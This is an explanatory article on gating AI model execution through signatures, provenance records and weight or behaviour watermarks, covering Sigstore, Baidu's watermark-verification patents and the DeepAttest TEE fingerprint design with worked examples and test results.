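# Checking a model's provenance and watermark before it is allowed to run

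## What does it mean to check a model before it runs?

Checking an AI model before it runs means looking for evidence of what the model is or where it came from, and letting it run only if that evidence satisfies a rule. The component that does this is called a gate, and the rule is its policy. The practice comes from ordinary software, where publishers have long signed their programs so that a computer can distinguish genuine copies from altered ones. Engineers now sign AI models too, and some have designed chips that run a model only if it carries a hidden mark.

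In one respect, models need such checks more than other software does, because nobody can read a model the way a programmer can read an ordinary program's code. A trained model consists of an architecture (the layout of its calculations) and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. Google (2025), announcing a software library for signing models, called the weights "uninspectable". A gate therefore relies on evidence that somebody attached to the model, or planted in it, beforehand.

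### From training to the first output

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer its customers' letters. Google describes the usual process in three stages. One team trains a large general model, a second trains it further for the task (fine-tuning), and a third builds the result into an application. The teams may work for different companies. Between stages, the model is kept in a model hub, an online repository such as Hugging Face or Kaggle.

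When training ends, the training machines write the weights to disk, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process. This is the best time to create the evidence that later checks will use, although there is nothing to refuse yet. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, advises producers to sign the model at this point and again at publication, since an insider could alter the files in between.

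The first place to check a model is the hub, which can examine files on upload and reject those with an invalid signature. The next is the server or device that receives the download. The third is between disk and memory. CoSAI would ideally have a check there as well, immediately before loading, because a file that passed on arrival can change while it is on the disk. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer, told the OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, that models should be signed at training and checked again before each use.

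The weights go from memory to an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and the model can be checked there too. *Hardware Accelerator and Method of Operating a Hardware Accelerator*, a patent application by Lehment and Michiels from the chip maker NXP, describes an accelerator that enables its own computing resources only after finding a predefined watermark in the model. Checks can also continue after the model starts producing output. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype that repeats its check as a language model writes on a phone or similar device. The suggested interval is about 50 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one by one) where privacy is critical, and 200 to 500 in ordinary conversation.

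Choosing where to check a model involves a tradeoff. A hub can block a bad file for everyone who would have downloaded it, but it can't inspect what is on the bank's disk. A gate beside the processor is close to the computation, but it is limited to the time and memory the device can spare.

### Hashes, signatures and watermarks

The simplest evidence is a hash, a short digest computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. The word "Hello", which differs by one bit when stored, gives a string beginning 185f8db3. A hundred-gigabyte model file also gives a 64-character digest, and changing one weight changes the digest.

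A hash alone is not enough, because whoever replaces the file can also replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. It is a value, made with a private key, that shows the key's holder vouched for that exact data. In the bank's case, the laboratory that trained the model hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that it keeps secret. The bank hashes the files on its own disk, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature with the laboratory's public key, which anyone may have. The check fails if even one weight has changed or if somebody else signed the list.

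When a model passes the check, the bank knows only that the holder of the signing key vouched for those bytes, not that the holder is trustworthy. CoSAI leaves that judgement to the user of the model, who decides in advance whose signatures to accept and can stop accepting them if a claim proves false. Signed statements can also include provenance, the record of who made a model, what it was made from, and how it has changed since. For example, a producer might sign a statement that it trained the model by a certain process on a certain dataset, and the bank's policy might bar models trained on data the bank distrusts.

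A model watermark is an identifying pattern that somebody deliberately puts into a model's weights or behaviour. NXP's *eIQ Watermarking Extension*, a tool for developers of image-recognition models, puts it in the behaviour. In the company's example, the owner of a model that recognises playing cards draws a cow, lays the drawing transparently over pictures of aces, and trains the model to label those pictures as jacks. Other training pictures of aces carry a different drawing and keep the label "ace", so that only the cow triggers the wrong answer. The model still recognises ordinary aces. An owner who suspects that another model is a copy shows it an ace overlaid with the secret cow drawing and checks whether it answers "jack".

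The pattern can instead be a string of bits in the weights that can be read only with a secret key. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the owner picks some of the weights and keeps a secret table of numbers. To read a bit, one multiplies each chosen weight by the matching number in a row of the table, adds the products and notes the sign. For the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the row 1, −1, 1 gives a sum of 0.6, which is positive, so the bit is 1. The row −1, 1, 1 gives −0.2, so the bit is 0. Extra training beforehand adjusts the weights until the sums have the signs the owner wants.

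Bits read from a real model may not all match. The share that differ from the expected ones is the bit error rate: three wrong bits in a hundred make 3%. A policy has to say how much error to tolerate, and the prototype of Zhang and colleagues tolerates none. Where the watermark is unique to one device, it is a device fingerprint. (Sun and colleagues use "fingerprint" in another sense, for traits that a model already has without anyone changing it.)

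A hash detects even the slightest tampering, but it cannot identify a copy of the model that has since had a little more training. Owners design watermarks to survive that kind of change, so a watermark may well survive a malicious change too. Sun and colleagues describe "fragile" marks that break on modification, for people worried about tampering, but the same mark can hardly also survive further training.

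### Marks in the model and marks in its output

People often confuse the model watermark with the output watermark, an identifying pattern in the text, pictures or other data that a model generates. An output watermark need not be present in the weights. In *Method and system for making an artificial intelligence inference*, a patent held by the Chinese company Baidu, an accelerator receives a trained model and, separately, a small program called a watermark kernel. The kernel runs the inference and adds the watermark to the results as it does so. A gate that searched that model's weights beforehand could find no watermark, even though the output would carry one.

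The playing-card model is the reverse case. It has a watermark, but its answers to ordinary pictures show no trace of it. A gate that reads weights therefore cannot enforce a rule that AI-generated pictures must carry a label. Nor can a detector that finds marks in pictures be used to determine whether a chip should load a model.

### The four parts of a gate

Every gate has four parts: the evidence it reads, the policy it applies, a component that decides, and a component that can stop execution. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the last two in its glossary as a "policy decision point", which evaluates policies, and a "policy enforcement point", which carries out the decision.

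*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes a similar division. Attestation means producing trustworthy evidence about what software or model is present or running. One machine supplies evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a third party acts on the result, for instance by refusing to send health records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

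A decision made under the ordinary operating system is only as safe as that system. Some designs therefore place the component that makes the decision in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the ordinary operating system by hardware or a small privileged program. The ordinary system and its memory are called the normal world. On devices with Arm processors, the TEE is usually TrustZone, and Zhang and colleagues put its secure memory at 10 to 32 megabytes. A language model is far too large for that, so inference stays in the normal world. Because the TEE inspects a model that runs outside it, the design needs a further safeguard to ensure that the model it inspects is the one that runs.

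On servers, ordinary software can control whether a model runs. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a check of this kind for Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. The table compares it with the two hardware designs.

| Gate | Evidence | Policy | What decides | What stops execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, on a server | A signature stored with the model's files | The signer must be the one the operator named | A small checking program that runs first | Kubernetes, which does not start the application if the check fails |
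| Zhang and colleagues, on a device | Bits decoded from the outputs of some of the model's layers | Every bit must match | Code in the TEE | A forced reset of the device |
| Lehment and Michiels, in an accelerator | A watermark in the model | The predefined watermark must be present | A verification unit | A resource unit, which enables the hardware only on success |

Without the fourth part, the check is only a label. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, puts a "Signed Models" badge on entries in its model catalogue, and users can verify the signatures with open-source tools. This provides useful evidence and a sound way of deciding, but the badge does not stop a user who skips the check from running the model.

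A gate can also make two kinds of mistake. It can admit a model that the policy prohibits, which is false acceptance, or block one that the policy allows, which is false rejection. False rejection can be as serious as false acceptance. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) observe that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack.

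### Who wants a gate, and against whom

A device maker wants to keep unapproved models off its hardware. Zhang and colleagues consider a vendor that tunes a language model to its own device and sells the two together. A reseller then swaps in another model. The buyer gets a worse or even unsafe assistant and blames the vendor, while the vendor's engineering work benefits a model it never approved. A gate for this vendor has to withstand people with physical access to the device.

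Model owners worry that someone will steal a model that was expensive to train. Sun and colleagues describe how a thief can crack a model the owner has distributed, or imitate one using its answers to queries. The copy runs on the thief's machine, where the thief has no reason to install a check that would block it, so watermarks such as NXP's serve mainly to prove copying afterwards.

An operator such as the bank worries about tampered files. Google lists possible damage ranging from slightly altered weights to hidden behaviours that only particular inputs trigger. A model file can also carry code that runs on the operator's computer. This is the easiest case because the operator owns the machine and wants the check to work.

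A state may fear models it considers dangerous, or models that lack the marks its rules require. Sun and colleagues, for example, mention criminals who use leaked generative models to make fake faces and videos. Most of the machines that could run such models belong to other people, so a state would have to persuade or require chip makers and operators to run gates for it.

A gate built for one of these parties may do nothing for another. The bank's gate admits whatever the bank's policy allows, so it doesn't protect a model's owner if the bank itself is using a stolen copy. The device maker's gate blocks the reseller's substitute but admits anything the maker approved, and Oesch and colleagues note that an approved model may itself be malicious. An owner's watermark can remain readable after someone sabotages the model, so finding the watermark doesn't assure the operator that the model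 is safe. Neither a watermark nor a signature can show the state that a model is harmless. At best, a signature can authenticate a statement that somebody tested the model and got a certain result.

### How far practice has come

Signature checks have reached deployed software. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with a signature. The software company Red Hat listed model signing and verification as an unfinished preview in version 1.3 of its signing product. By April 2026, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:8437* (2026) had announced general availability of the command-line tool for these tasks, and Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50904* (2026) announced an updated release in August.

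Verification on request is an ordinary product, but someone must remember to run it. Operators can also install a gate that automatically refuses models that fail verification, but they do so at their own risk. Red Hat's gate, which verifies signatures before a program may start, was still a "Tech Preview" in Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026), issued on the same August day as the update to its on-request tool. According to Red Hat's *Release Notes*, Tech Preview features may be incomplete, fall outside the company's production support agreements, and are not recommended for production. Sigstore described its own version as alpha software, and IBM, which signs its Granite models, calls model signing experimental.

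Watermark gates are less developed, and are known from patents and research prototypes. *Systems and methods for verifying a watermark of an AI model*, another Baidu patent, covers running inference after a watermark check succeeds. A patent shows that someone has claimed a design, not that a chip is on sale. Among the prototypes, Zhang and colleagues present theirs as the successor to DeepAttest, which handled only models with millions of parameters. The November 2026 survey by Oesch and colleagues still lists watermarks as a way to prove ownership or trace a leak, and relies on authenticated boot and updates to keep out unapproved models. NXP already offers developers a watermarking tool, but its accelerator that blocks unmarked models is still a patent application.

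## What can a policy require of a model and its watermark?

Baidu's US patent 11,582,260, *Systems and methods for verifying a watermark of an AI model*, specifies what a policy can require of a model and its watermark. It describes an accelerator that reads a model's watermark when an application requests an inference, tests the watermark against a policy, and returns the results with a signed statement about the test. Two inventors at Baidu's American subsidiary applied for the patent in November 2019, and the patent office granted it in February 2023.

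*Systems and Methods for Learning New Watermark Algorithms* (Cheng and Liu, 2021), a sister application with the same description, gives two reasons for the work. First, a trained model is "portable", so people can use it without authorisation, which the policy is meant to prevent. Second, a computer that hands a task to an accelerator has no proof that the results come from trusted hardware, and the signed statement is meant to provide that proof.

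### From request to answer

The design has a host, which is the server that runs the application, and an accelerator connected to it. In the bank's case, the program that answers customers' letters runs on the host and the model runs on the accelerator. A check then goes as follows:

1. The application sends an inference request, with a customer's letter as the input.
2. The accelerator reads the model's metadata, a label kept with the model, which states the type of watermark and may state the version of the watermark algorithm (the procedure that put the mark there).
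3. The type selects one of several policies.
4. The accelerator extracts the watermark and verifies it by the method that suits its type.
5. If the model satisfies the policy, the accelerator runs it on the letter.
6. The accelerator returns the answer to the application, together with a verification proof.

In practice, the accelerator has to read the metadata before it extracts the watermark, because in the patent's description the metadata specifies how to extract it. The patent's first claim lists the two in the opposite order, with extraction before the metadata.

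The verification proof is the accelerator's digital signature on a hash of the verification result, the watermarked model, the inference results, or some combination of these. What the proof shows depends on which of these are hashed, and the patent leaves that open by joining them with "and/or". A hash of the verification result alone would show that some model passed a check, but not that this model produced the accompanying inference results. The patent also doesn't list the policy among the things to hash. The proof therefore shows the application that the model passed, but the application needs another source to determine whether the policy required four kinds of evidence or one.

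### Two types of watermark

The first type of watermark is in the model's structure or weights. The algorithm adds dummy layers, which the model does not really use, or slightly changes existing weights at chosen positions. The inventors call such a change a "peppercorn" value and give 0.000001221 as an example. Adding this to a weight of 0.25 would give 0.250001221, and the check would look for those trailing digits at the agreed positions.

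A change that small should hardly affect the model's answers, but it is easy to lose. People often store models in 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the common half-precision format, the values just above 0.25 are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding to the nearest one would erase the change. Someone who converts a model only to save memory could therefore remove its watermark by accident.

The second type uses hidden training data, as NXP's playing-card watermark does. The algorithm adds extra examples to the training data, and the people who train the model cannot retrieve them. One of these hidden inputs might later make an image generator draw its maker's logo. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) had proposed the principle for companies that sell trained models before Baidu filed.

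The gate can check a hidden-training-data mark without looking at the weights. All About Circuits' *Protect Machine Learning IP* notes this advantage in NXP's tool. However, the accelerator has to run the model before the gate can decide whether to approve it. This trial uses the gate's own input, so no customer's letter reaches an unapproved model, but an operator who wants no unapproved model to execute cannot use these marks.

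### The four criteria

The patent gives an example policy with four criteria. The watermark must be of a particular type, come from an acceptable version of the algorithm, and belong to a particular source, "and/or" the model must have a valid signature from a trusted source such as an accelerator. An operator can apply a policy to one model or to a whole category, and two accelerators on the same host can have different policies.

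A policy can require a particular *type* of watermark. Meeting this requirement reveals very little about a model's origin, because anyone can use the same type. The requirement is useful mainly for excluding types that the operator considers too weak. To check it, the gate needs the type indicator from the metadata and the information required to read that type of mark. This information is the positions and the pattern if the mark is in altered weights, or the secret input and expected output if it was made with hidden training data.

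*Algorithm version.* Watermark algorithms change, and the inventors suggest giving each version a globally unique identifier. An operator can then reject marks from a version it no longer trusts. The version does not show how old the model is, though, because anyone who has kept an old algorithm can still use it. The gate needs the version from the metadata, a list of the versions it accepts, and a working reader for each.

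A watermark reader built for one version may not work on another. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring TrustMark* documents this for TrustMark, a tool that marks pictures, not models. It has four variants, and a picture marked with one cannot be decoded with another. Somebody also has to maintain the list of versions. For media, the standards body C2PA keeps a public register that gives each algorithm a number, a type and a date of entry. A version criterion for models would need something similar.

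*Source.* The watermark must match one that belongs to a particular organisation, group or team. A match means the model probably descends from something that organisation made, barring forgery or an error in reading the mark. It doesn't show that the organisation made this copy or would approve of it. NXP advertises that its watermark carries over into a clone, meaning a model trained on the original's answers. This helps an owner prove theft, but it is a drawback when deciding whether a model may run, because a thief's clone would meet the source criterion as well as the original does.

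To apply the criterion, the gate needs a table that links watermarks to organisations, as well as any secrets needed to read the watermarks. In the patent, the accelerator keeps a table that links models or watermarks to policies, but the patent does not specify who decides which watermark belongs to which organisation.

*Signature from a trusted accelerator.* In Baidu's design, an accelerator chip signs the model, whereas the laboratory in Section 1 signed its own. The host chooses a watermark algorithm, and the accelerator embeds the watermark and hashes the marked files. It then signs the hash with a key derived from a root credential, a secret built into the chip that software cannot read. Checking both the signature and the watermark later is what the inventors call "two-factor verification". The design allows MD5 as the hash function, which is a poor choice because researchers have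 known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

A valid signature shows that a particular accelerator once held and signed these exact bytes, but not who supplied them. In one variant of the design, the accelerator receives a finished model from the host during inference and checks it for a watermark. If it finds none, it adds one and signs the result. A model of unknown origin could therefore receive a new watermark and a signature from a trusted chip. The host can check whether an application has permission to use the accelerator, but that permission gives little reason to believe a claim about where the model came from.

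For this criterion, the gate needs the public keys of all the accelerators it trusts. The accelerator returns its public key with the signature and the files. The gate should not accept that key just because it arrives with the model, for the same reason that it should not accept a hash published beside a file. It has to trace the key back to the chip's root credential. The patent's examples of trusted signers are the accelerator itself and others that communicate with the same host. A model signed on another company's server would fail unless the two companies had exchanged keys.

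### Three models and one policy

Suppose the bank's policy includes all four requirements. The model must have a hidden-training-data watermark, the watermark must come from version 3 or 4 of the algorithm and belong to the laboratory, and the signature must come from one of the bank's accelerators.

Three models arrive. The first is the laboratory's current model, with a version 4 watermark and a valid signature. The second is a copy that the bank's staff fine-tuned on old letters. Its watermark survived, but the weights changed, so the signature no longer matches. The third comes from the bank's archive and has a valid signature and a version 1 watermark. The bank has retired that version, but the accelerator can still read it.

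| Test | Current model | Fine-tuned copy | Archived model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-training-data type | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Version 3 or 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Laboratory's watermark | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signature from the bank's accelerator | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Result if all four are necessary** | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| **Result if any one is enough** | Runs | Runs | Runs |

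The last two rows have the same evidence and criteria, but the criteria are joined by "and" in the first and "or" in the second. Adding a criterion makes a policy stricter under "and" but looser under "or". An "or" policy is only as strict as its loosest criterion, which here is the watermark's type. The bank would therefore run a stranger's model with any hidden-training-data watermark, even if the laboratory had never heard of it. The patent's example uses "and/or", so it covers policies ranging from strict to nearly open.

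Whether the two refusals under the strict policy are mistakes depends on what the bank wanted. Refusing the fine-tuned copy was correct if the bank meant to keep out every altered model, but it was a false rejection if the bank meant to let its own staff adapt the model. The bank could easily have an accelerator sign the new version, but it would then have to decide which employees may ask for a signature. Getting the archived model accepted is harder because it needs a new watermark, which for this type of watermark means more training, and then a new signature.

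The four criteria are also less independent than they appear in the table. The gate reads the type, the version and the source from one watermark and its label, so a successful forgery would satisfy all three criteria. Only the signature provides separate evidence. If the bank already requires the laboratory's watermark, it gains much more by adding the signature than by adding the version.

### Replacing the watermark algorithm

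Baidu divided the ideas in the shared description among several patents. TREA's *Yong Liu*, a listing of one inventor's work, has 30 patents that the company received between June 2022 and October 2023. Four of them cover the life of a watermark:

| US patent | Issued | What the accelerator does |
|---|---|---|
| 11,481,678 | October 2022 | Generates new variants of a watermark algorithm |
| 11,574,032 | February 2023 | Marks a model and signs it |
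| 11,579,928 | February 2023 | Obtains a watermark algorithm that it lacks |
| 11,582,260 | February 2023 | Verifies a watermark when an application requests inference |

The accelerator can obtain an algorithm at runtime. If an application requests an algorithm that the accelerator does not have, the accelerator notifies the cloud provider, which either supplies the algorithm or opens a dedicated channel through which the application can send it. The accelerator then loads the algorithm into its watermark unit, where later requests can also use it. The description presents this as a way to mark models, but a gate needs the same facility to keep up with new versions.

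An algorithm that nobody uses for a set time can expire, and the accelerator deletes it to make room. Expiry differs from retirement under a policy. In the example, the archived model failed only the version test, because the accelerator could still read its mark. If the algorithm had been deleted, the accelerator could not have read the mark, and the model would have failed the source test as well. An operator with rarely used models would have to keep the old algorithms or fetch them again when needed.

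A watermark algorithm may come from the cloud provider, one of its users, an application on a user's device, or an application on the host. This may do little harm if the algorithm only marks models, but if it decides whether a model is acceptable, the person whose model is being tested could also supply the test. A dedicated channel protects the algorithm in transit but doesn't guarantee that the sender is honest. Another title on TREA's list, "Method and system for validating kernel objects", concerns checks on the kernels that a host sends to an accelerator. A gate would need to check every watermark algorithm it accepts just as carefully.

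In Cheng and Liu's sister application, the accelerator also develops new algorithms. It starts from a baseline algorithm and adjusts settings such as the number of dummy layers or the size of the changes to the weights. After each adjustment, it compares the model's accuracy with and without the watermark and scores the watermark's compatibility with that type of model. Cheng and Liu's example scores are 0.3 for a dummy layer in a deep network, 0.7 for slightly altered weights and 1 for hidden training data. The accelerator uses a weighted combination of accuracy and compatibility to choose its next adjustment. This may improve the watermarks, but it gives the operator more versions to track, and the combined score doesn't measure how hard a watermark is to forge.

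### When the host checks the accelerator

In some related filings, the host tests the accelerator instead. In *Method and System for Signing an Artificial Intelligence Watermark Using a Query* (Liu and Cheng, 2021), the host sends the accelerator a model, followed by a query that makes the model reveal its watermark. The accelerator runs the query, signs the watermark and returns it. The host then compares the watermark with a copy it already has, or runs the same query through the model on its own processor and compares the results. If they differ, the host can stop sending work. In some versions, the accelerator cannot detect that the query is a test.

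*Method and system for signing an artificial intelligence watermark using a kernel* (2022) gives the host more control, because the host also sends the kernel that extracts the watermark. The accelerator runs this kernel and signs the result, so it doesn't need its own watermark reader.

Such a test would suit a customer who rents computing power and suspects that the provider is running a cheaper model than the one the customer sent. It doesn't keep unapproved models off the accelerator, because the host chose the model. It also checks the model only at the moment of the test, so later answers could come from a different one. The gate in patent 11,582,260 protects whoever sets the accelerator's policy, while the query protects whoever controls the host. These are the same party in the bank's own data centre, but may be different parties in a rented one.

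### Weak points in the design

The most serious weakness is that the metadata selects the policy, so anyone who can edit the metadata can influence which rules the model has to satisfy. If the bank has a strict policy for one type of watermark and a lenient one for another, the strict policy protects the bank only if nobody can pass off one type as the other. The accelerator's signature covers the "AI model/watermark binary file(s)", but the patent does not say whether the metadata is part of those files. Even if it is, the signature is one of the criteria within a policy, so the gate may rely on the metadata before checking the signature, or under a policy that does not require one.

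The remedy is to sign the metadata together with the weights and verify that signature first, whatever the type. The gate should also refuse a model whose label is missing or unknown. Alternatively, the operator can leave the label out of the decision. The gate could identify each model by its hash and look up its policy in the patent's table of models and policies, but every fine-tuned copy would then need a new entry.

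A second problem lies in the claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. In claim 1, the accelerator verifies the watermark, applies the model to the inputs, and sends the proof and the results, but the second step does not depend on the first. Claim 2 adds that the accelerator produces results after it has verified the watermark successfully. The description agrees with claim 2, since its verification module allows inference if the model satisfies the policy, but it gives no procedure for failure. An accelerator that ran every model and attached an accurate report of failed checks would appear to fit claim 1. It would not be a gate as defined in section 1, because it could not stop a model from running. The application would have to decide whether to discard results it perhaps shouldn't use.

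The description also leaves open where the check runs. The watermark unit can be hardware inside the accelerator, or the host can send code that does the same job. A bank that trusts its own host may find the code acceptable, but a device maker who expects the owner to tamper with the host would need the hardware version and would have to make sure that nobody could bypass it.

The patent reports no experiments, so it does not show how often the check admits a model it should refuse or refuses one it should admit, how long the check takes, or how much a watermark reduces accuracy. The compatibility scores are illustrations. A patent office does not ask for such results, but without them an operator cannot tell whether the four criteria would work on a real model, let alone on the large language models that have appeared since 2019.

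The patent also gives no indication of a product. The public record of *Systems and methods for verifying a watermark of an AI model* lists Baidu USA as the only owner. The chip company Kunlunxin co-owns a related patent, *Method and system for artificial intelligence model training using a watermark-enabled kernel* (Cheng and Liu, 2023), which covers marking a model during training. This gives Kunlunxin rights in the marking method but does not show that any of its chips check watermarks.

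## How can a secure processor read a mark in the weights and stop a model?

Baidu's patent reports no measurements, but *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier design of the same kind, does. It was described in June 2019, five months before Baidu applied for the patent. Its gate reads a device fingerprint from a model's weights inside a TEE and stops the model unless every bit is correct. The group, mostly at the University of California, San Diego, presented it as the first method for attesting a neural network on the device that runs it. DeepAttest is now dated, since it was tested on small image classifiers and Intel has withdrawn part of what the prototype relied on, but it is still the clearest worked example of such a gate.

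### What the device maker gets

DeepAttest protects the device maker, who wants, largely for commercial reasons, to decide which models run on the hardware it sells. *Towards Holistic Secure and Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Chen, 2022) describes an arrangement in which the maker generates secret keys and a set of marked models, stores the keys in the device's TEE, and sells the marked models to the device's users. A model from anywhere else fails the check, no matter how good or harmless it is.

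Chen, Fu and colleagues look back on the project in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023). They mention customers who run a competitor's model, attackers who alter a model to change its predictions, and users who keep using a device after their licence has expired. The last is the hardest to prevent because a fingerprint has no expiry date. The maker would have to replace the device's keys when the licence ended, which the design permits if the TEE accepts remote updates.

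### Writing the fingerprint into the weights

The maker marks an already trained model once, before delivery. The procedure needs a codebook and two secret tables of numbers.

The codebook, *C*, is a table of zeros and ones in which each column is the code of one device. If codes are *v* bits long, the maker also generates an orthogonal matrix *U* with *v* columns, u₁ to uᵥ. Each column is a direction of length one, at right angles to all the others. To build a device's fingerprint *f*, the maker adds uᵢ if bit *i* of the code is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0:

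f = ±u₁ ± u₂ ± … ± uᵥ

Because the directions are at right angles, anyone who knows them can recover the bits of the code from the sum. Suppose there are only two directions, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), and the device's code is 10. The fingerprint is u₁ − u₂ = (1.4, 0.2). Multiplying it by u₁, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, so the first bit is 1. Doing the same with u₂ gives −1.12 + 0.12 = −1, so the second bit is 0.

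Next, the maker has to get *f* into the model. The maker chooses one or more layers and averages each layer's weights over its outputs, which leaves a shorter list *w* of *N* numbers. A convolutional layer (the kind that scans a picture for small patterns) with 3-by-3 filters, 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 36,864 weights, and averaging reduces them to 576. The other secret table, the projection matrix *X*, consists of random numbers and converts the *N* averages into *v* numbers, written *Xw*. The maker then fine-tunes the model to make this loss as small as possible:

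L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)

L₀ is the ordinary training loss, which measures the model's mistakes at its task. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between *f* and *Xw*, and it is zero when the projected weights equal the fingerprint. The constant γ controls how much the fingerprint counts relative to the task. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1 and fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through the training data). The method works because large networks have more weights than they need, so many settings of those weights give about the same accuracy. Fine-tuning moves the weights toward a setting that also carries the fingerprint.

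Every device with its own fingerprint needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model. A company that ships a million devices would have to fine-tune a million copies, or give a whole product line the same fingerprint. Sharing a fingerprint would require much less fine-tuning, but a secret extracted from one device would then help an attacker against every device in the line.

### A seven-bit check

To check a model, code in the TEE projects the averaged weights with *X* and multiplies the result by each column of *U*. The maker can combine *X* and *U* in advance, so each check needs only one multiplication of *w* by a stored table. In a real model the results are only close to +1 or −1, so the code uses a threshold (0.85 in the tests) to turn them into bits.

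Chen and colleagues illustrate the check with a codebook for seven devices. Device 1 has the code 0010111, so its fingerprint is −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇. The table shows what device 1's check recovers from its approved model, from the same model after a change that flips the last bit, and from a model marked for device 7.

| Model on device 1 | Recovered signs | Recovered code | Wrong bits | Result |
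|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | − − + − + + + | 0010111 | 0 of 7 | Runs |
| Approved model, last bit flipped | − − + − + + − | 0010110 | 1 of 7 | Refused |
| Model marked for device 7 | + + + − − − + | 1110001 | 4 of 7 | Refused |

One wrong bit is a bit error rate of about 14%, and DeepAttest refuses any model with a rate above zero. The maker also approved the model in the last row, but for a different device. DeepAttest refuses it, so a customer cannot buy one marked model and run a copy on a second machine.

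Seven bits are enough for an illustration but not for security. If each bit recovered from an unmarked model were a coin toss, a seven-bit code would match by accident once in 128 tries. The tests used 31 bits, which would match by accident about once in two billion tries.

Even when every bit is correct, this check is less strict than a hash check. It reduces averages to a few bits, so many different sets of weights produce the same code. A match shows that the marked layers still carry the fingerprint, but not that every weight is the one the maker delivered.

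### What starts a check

A gate that checks a model only at start-up can miss a substitution a minute later. DeepAttest therefore has a start-up trigger and two more that can fire while the model is running. The start-up check proceeds as follows:

1. The operating system detects that a neural network program is asking to start, and this triggers the check.
2. The program waits. If the operating system can lock the memory that contains the weights, it does so.
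3. The TEE copies the weights of the marked layers into its secure memory.
4. Code in the TEE recovers the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one, giving up at the first mismatch.
5. If the bit error rate is zero, the program runs. Otherwise the check issues a command to abort it.

While the model runs, the check repeats whenever the operating system reports a change to the memory pages that hold the program, and at fixed intervals set by a trusted timer. The start-up trigger deals with a model altered beforehand, and the other two triggers deal with tampering during execution.

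Secure memory can be too small to hold all of a model's weights. Chen and colleagues report that Intel SGX, the TEE on their test machine, has 128 megabytes of secure memory, while ResNet-101, a well-known image model, needs 189. DeepAttest therefore copies only the marked layers, one piece at a time. One thread fetches the next piece while another processes the previous one, which made the check 1.42 times as fast on average.

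Two of the three triggers depend on the operating system, which an attacker may control. The design allows for three situations. In the best one, the operating system is trustworthy and can lock the memory. In the second, it cannot lock the memory but can report changes to it. In the worst, it may be corrupt, and only the hardware's clock is reliable. The timer is then the only reliable trigger, and a substituted model can run until the timer triggers the next check.

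In the worst case, the TEE correctly decides to abort, but a corrupt operating system ignores the command. DeepAttest does not explain what would then stop the model. It specifies the other three parts of a gate (the evidence, the policy and the component that decides) more fully. The later design by Zhang and colleagues uses a forced reset to stop the model.

### Hiding the marked weights

The check reads only some of the weights, so an attacker might alter the others. If the marked weights sat together in memory, an attacker could overwrite large stretches without touching them. DeepAttest therefore stores the weights in a shuffled order that the maker chooses and keeps secret. This scatters the marked blocks of memory among the unmarked ones, so someone who overwrites a stretch at random is likely to hit a marked block.

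Chen and colleagues calculate how likely. Let λ be the share of blocks that are marked, and let *X* now stand for the gap between one marked block and the next (the paper uses the same letter for the projection matrix). If the marked blocks are scattered independently, the chance that a gap is at least *s* blocks long is

P(X ≥ s) = e^(−λs)

If a tenth of the blocks are marked, λ is 0.1. A gap then has room for a 10-block insertion with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and for a 50-block insertion with probability e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The paper's formula for *k* separate segments of *s* blocks each is a sum over the possible numbers of large enough gaps, which simplifies to e^(−λks). The probability depends only on the total number of blocks inserted, so five segments of 10 blocks are as likely to escape detection as one segment of 50.

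These figures assume that the attacker does not know the shuffled order and chooses positions at random, so the formula gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows where the marked blocks are. Keeping the order secret may be difficult, because inference runs in the normal world and the program there needs each weight in its proper place. The paper does not explain how the program gets correctly ordered weights without revealing the shuffled order to an attacker who controls the same machine.

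Small changes are also likely to go undetected under this formula. With λ at 0.1, a change to a single block escapes detection about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested settings that limit the chance of success to 10% for an attacker who alters more than 4% of the memory. By the same formula, an attacker who altered only 1% would succeed a little over half the time.

### Tests on four image models

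Chen and colleagues tested DeepAttest on four image classifiers. MNIST-CNN reads handwritten digits, CIFAR-WRN sorts small pictures into ten classes, and VGG16 and MobileNet were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team made 31 copies of each classifier, gave every copy a different fingerprint, and averaged the copies' accuracy.

| Model | Size | Share marked | Accuracy before marking | Accuracy after marking |
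|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CNN | 1.3 MB | 10.1% | 99.52% | 99.66% |
| CIFAR-WRN | 2.4 MB | 12.3% | 91.85% | 92.03% |
| VGG16 | 276.7 MB | 10.2% | 91.20% | 91.23% |
| MobileNet | 8.4 MB | 12.6% | 85.83% | 85.75% |

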